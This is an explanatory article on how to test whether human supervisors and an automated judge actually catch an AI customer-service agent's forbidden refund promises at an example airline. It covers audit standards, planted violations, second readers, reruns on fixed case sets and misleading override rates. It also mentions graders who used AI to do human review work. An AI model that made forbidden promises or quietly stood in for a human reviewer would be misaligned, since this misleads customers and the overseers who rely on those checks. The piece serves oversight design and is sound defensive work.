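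Auditors test the design of such a control separately from its operation. A well-designed review would catch important errors if a competent person with enough authority carried it out as written. At the airline, a supervisor would need to know the rules, see the fare conditions beside the reply, have time to read both, and be able to block the reply before the customer gets it. The review must also be detailed enough to find individual errors. A manager who checks the weekly number of flags might notice a sudden jump but would miss an individual bad promise.

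The alert gives an example of a test of operation at a company with four branches. Every month, each branch's financial controller compares expenses with last year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. For some of these reviews, the auditor repeats the analysis using the same information the controller used and compares the results. The auditor also looks at what the controller and the chief financial officer discussed and whether the company corrected anything. If the controller worked from computer-generated reports, the auditor needs evidence that they were complete and accurate.

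An auditor could test the airline's supervisors in much the same way, by judging a sample of approved and blocked replies using the screen the supervisor saw. The auditor would also have to check where the fare conditions on the screen came from, because even a careful supervisor would reach wrong verdicts if they came from an outdated file.

The PCAOB also warns auditors that finding no errors in the accounts does not show that a control works. Similarly, a month without refund disputes is poor evidence that supervisors are paying attention, because the agent may have made few forbidden promises that month.

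Professional auditors often fall short of this standard. In the 2010 inspections, PCAOB staff examined 309 audits and found 46 (15%) in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on internal control. Some firms had relied on management reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the risks.

Some companies are concerned about how much supporting detail auditors and inspectors now require for these reviews, according to an article in CFO. Their concern is reasonable, since repeating a review takes about as long as doing it the first time. The PCAOB ties the amount of testing to the risk, which at the airline would mean testing the checks on passengers' travel plans more heavily than the checks on small refunds.

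### Planting known violations

Repeating a sample of reviews works poorly when violations are rare. If 1% of replies contain a forbidden promise, a random sample of 30 has about a one-in-four chance of including any. The auditor and the supervisor could agree on all 30 simply because there were no violations to find.

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns at once that it was a test, and the airport records hits and misses. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same idea when it replaced a permission prompt with a dangerous command. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone deliberately gives a reviewer misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

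At the airline, a seeded violation would be a realistic reply with a forbidden promise in it. The software has to keep the reply from reaching a customer even if the supervisor approves it. The airline should base some seeds on promises that the automated judge missed, including indirectly worded ones, because using only blatant promises would overstate how well supervisors catch violations. It also has to leave the seeds out of its count of real violations.

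A supervisor who expects a test can score perfectly by blocking every reply, so the airline should add compliant replies that look suspicious, such as a refund promise to a passenger whose flight it cancelled. It can also show a false "complies" verdict from the automated judge beside some of the seeded violations. The difference between supervisors' catch rates with the false verdict and with no verdict measures how far they defer to the judge.

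A pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the airline wants supervisors to catch at least 80% of violations and uses 60 seeds. By the interval method described earlier, they would have to catch at least 55 of the 60 to put the lower end of the range for their true catch rate above 80%.

Seeds can also distort the measurement, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The 1,740 unflagged conversations that the airline's reviewers read each month contain about three violations. Adding 60 seeds in one month would raise the share of violations from 0.2% to 3.5%, so the result would overstate how well reviewers do in an ordinary month. Spreading the seeds over six months would keep the share below 1%. Better still, the airline could plant seeds permanently, so that test conditions match ordinary work.

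### Second readers, repeat tests and records

Planted violations test only for the kinds that somebody thought to plant. A second supervisor who reads the same real conversations, without seeing the first one's verdicts, can find other kinds. The overlap between the violations each supervisor finds also gives a rough idea of how many both have missed.

Suppose two supervisors each read the same 300 refund conversations, which takes 15 hours per person. One finds 20 violations and the other finds 18, an expert confirms all of them, and 15 appear on both lists. The first supervisor found 15 of the second's 18, or 83%. If that is also the share of all violations that the first supervisor finds, the total is

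20 × 18 / 15 = 24

Together they found 23 violations, so there is about one more that neither found. If the two tend to miss the same violations, the number missed is higher, and the airline needs an expert with more time to find them.

The person who does the second reading should not report to the manager in charge of the first. The PCAOB considers people who test a control to be less objective if they report to those who run it.

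#### Rerunning the same cases

Test results also go out of date. Auditors who test a control mid-year have to update their evidence for the rest of the year. According to the PCAOB, simply asking whether anything has changed may be enough when the risk is low, but is unlikely to be for a complex or subjective control. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat tests of human oversight, but name system updates and staff changes as possible triggers.

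The airline can keep a fixed set of labelled cases and rerun the automated judge on it whenever the model, prompt or policy changes. Suppose the set contains 200 violations, of which the old judge missed 34 and a new version misses 44. The new version misses 16 that the old one caught and catches 6 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, at least 16 of these 22 changes would go against the new version only about 3% of the time. If each version were tested on a different set of 200 violations, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The fixed set therefore gives stronger evidence from the same number of cases, and an engineer can read the 16 new misses to find out what went wrong.

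A policy change can make the labels wrong. If the airline starts to allow refunds for bereavement, an expert has to relabel those cases before the rerun. The set also needs new cases from time to time, because the agent may start to word its promises differently. Nobody should use the set to tune the judge. Supervisors need fresh cases of similar difficulty, since they may remember the old ones.

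#### Keeping what the reviewer saw

To repeat a review, an auditor needs to know what was on the supervisor's screen. The airline should save the reply, the fare conditions, the policy version, any verdict from the automated judge and when it appeared, and the supervisor's decision and reason. The logs that Article 26 requires may not contain all of this, because they come from the AI system and the supervisor may work in different software.

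The written reason is especially useful when a supervisor departs from the policy file. In the earlier example, an approved refund promise looked like a violation because the airline had suspended its fare conditions during a storm without updating the file. If the supervisor writes "fare conditions suspended at noon", an auditor can check that explanation. Langer and colleagues describe the danger that an organisation will justify its arrangements after the event as the best possible, and records made at the time also guard against this.

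Reading times can expose some failures. A supervisor who approved 40 long conversations in ten minutes can't have read them, but one who took two hours may have spent most of that time on something else. The supervisor may also have handed the job to another AI. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An airline that wants a human opinion should therefore record which tools its supervisors use.

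### What an override rate of 1% can mean

Many organisations will already have an override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject. This rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the reviewer, so very different situations can produce the same rate. The same is true of the share of outputs that an automated judge flags. In each row below, a supervisor reads 10,000 replies and rejects 100 of them.

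| Situation | Violations in the replies | Violations rejected | Compliant replies rejected | Violations sent | Extra rejections if the airline adds 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive supervisor | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Poor agent, inattentive supervisor | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10 |
| Supervisor who clicks at random | 200 | 2 | 98 | 198 | 1 |

A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% over a year, the agent may have improved or the supervisors may have stopped checking. Setting a minimum rate would make matters worse, because a supervisor who has to reject 3% of replies will reject some compliant ones when fewer than 3% break policy.

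The log of overrides that the ICO asks for is more informative than the rate, because an expert can check whether each override was right. But the log leaves out the violations a supervisor missed. The inattentive supervisor in the table would do best on the expert's check, because all 100 of their rejections were correct, compared with 90 of the attentive supervisor's, even though they missed 900 violations. The airline would have to test the approvals too. Seeds clearly separate the three supervisors, as the last column shows.

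### Does required review protect anyone but the organisation?

Some researchers doubt that laws should rely on human review at all. Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with defendants' files described earlier, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms do. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

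In what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A supervisor who has to clear 400 conversations in a day would be in this position, because their name is beside the bad promise even though the airline chose the caseload.

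Removing the reviewer can also do harm. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated systems that shut drivers out of their accounts. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's system could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority found that Uber had not given drivers proper information or adequate human review. Its investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. The case shows why people want a human to look at such decisions, but not how many wrong deactivations a reviewer would have reversed.

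Green proposes testing human oversight rather than simply removing it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead. Seeds and second readers could supply part of that evidence, but they can't settle whether the system should exist. If an AI rejects job applicants for reasons that have nothing to do with the job, a reviewer who applies the same criteria perfectly will confirm those unfair rejections.

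The law also partly addresses the worry about blame by putting the duty on the organisation. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for finding competent reviewers and supporting them. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's warning in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. But a regulator's view of the company doesn't stop a court, a customer or an employer from also blaming the person who approved the output.

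Research on doctors suggests that this risk is real. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock jurors. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that an AI flagged, and 78.7% of the time when a radiologist had missed a lung cancer that the AI flagged. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

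The AI was right in both cases, so jurors could reasonably think that the radiologist had ignored a useful warning. The trials don't show that people blame doctors for correctly overruling an AI. But a doctor has to decide before anyone knows who is right, when agreeing with the AI is the safer choice. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

The airline's supervisors could respond in the same way. About 400 of the judge's 1,226 monthly flags are false alarms, and a supervisor who fears blame for releasing a flagged reply may leave most of those 400 replies blocked. In an opinion column, McClune argues more generally that the EU AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but that workplaces penalise people for doing so. An airline could test this claim by checking its own records for what happened to supervisors after they overruled the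 judge.

Jurors were less likely to rule against the doctor when they knew the AI's error rate. The airline can therefore protect its supervisors, and make them more willing to disagree with the judge, by recording the judge's false alarm rate beside each flag. It should also record the supervisors' own miss rate. If they wrongly release 10% of flagged violations in tests, about 83 forbidden promises a month will get past them at the current workload. A manager who has seen that figure and keeps the arrangement has accepted those promises on the airline's behalf, and has little reason to blame a supervisor who approved one of them.
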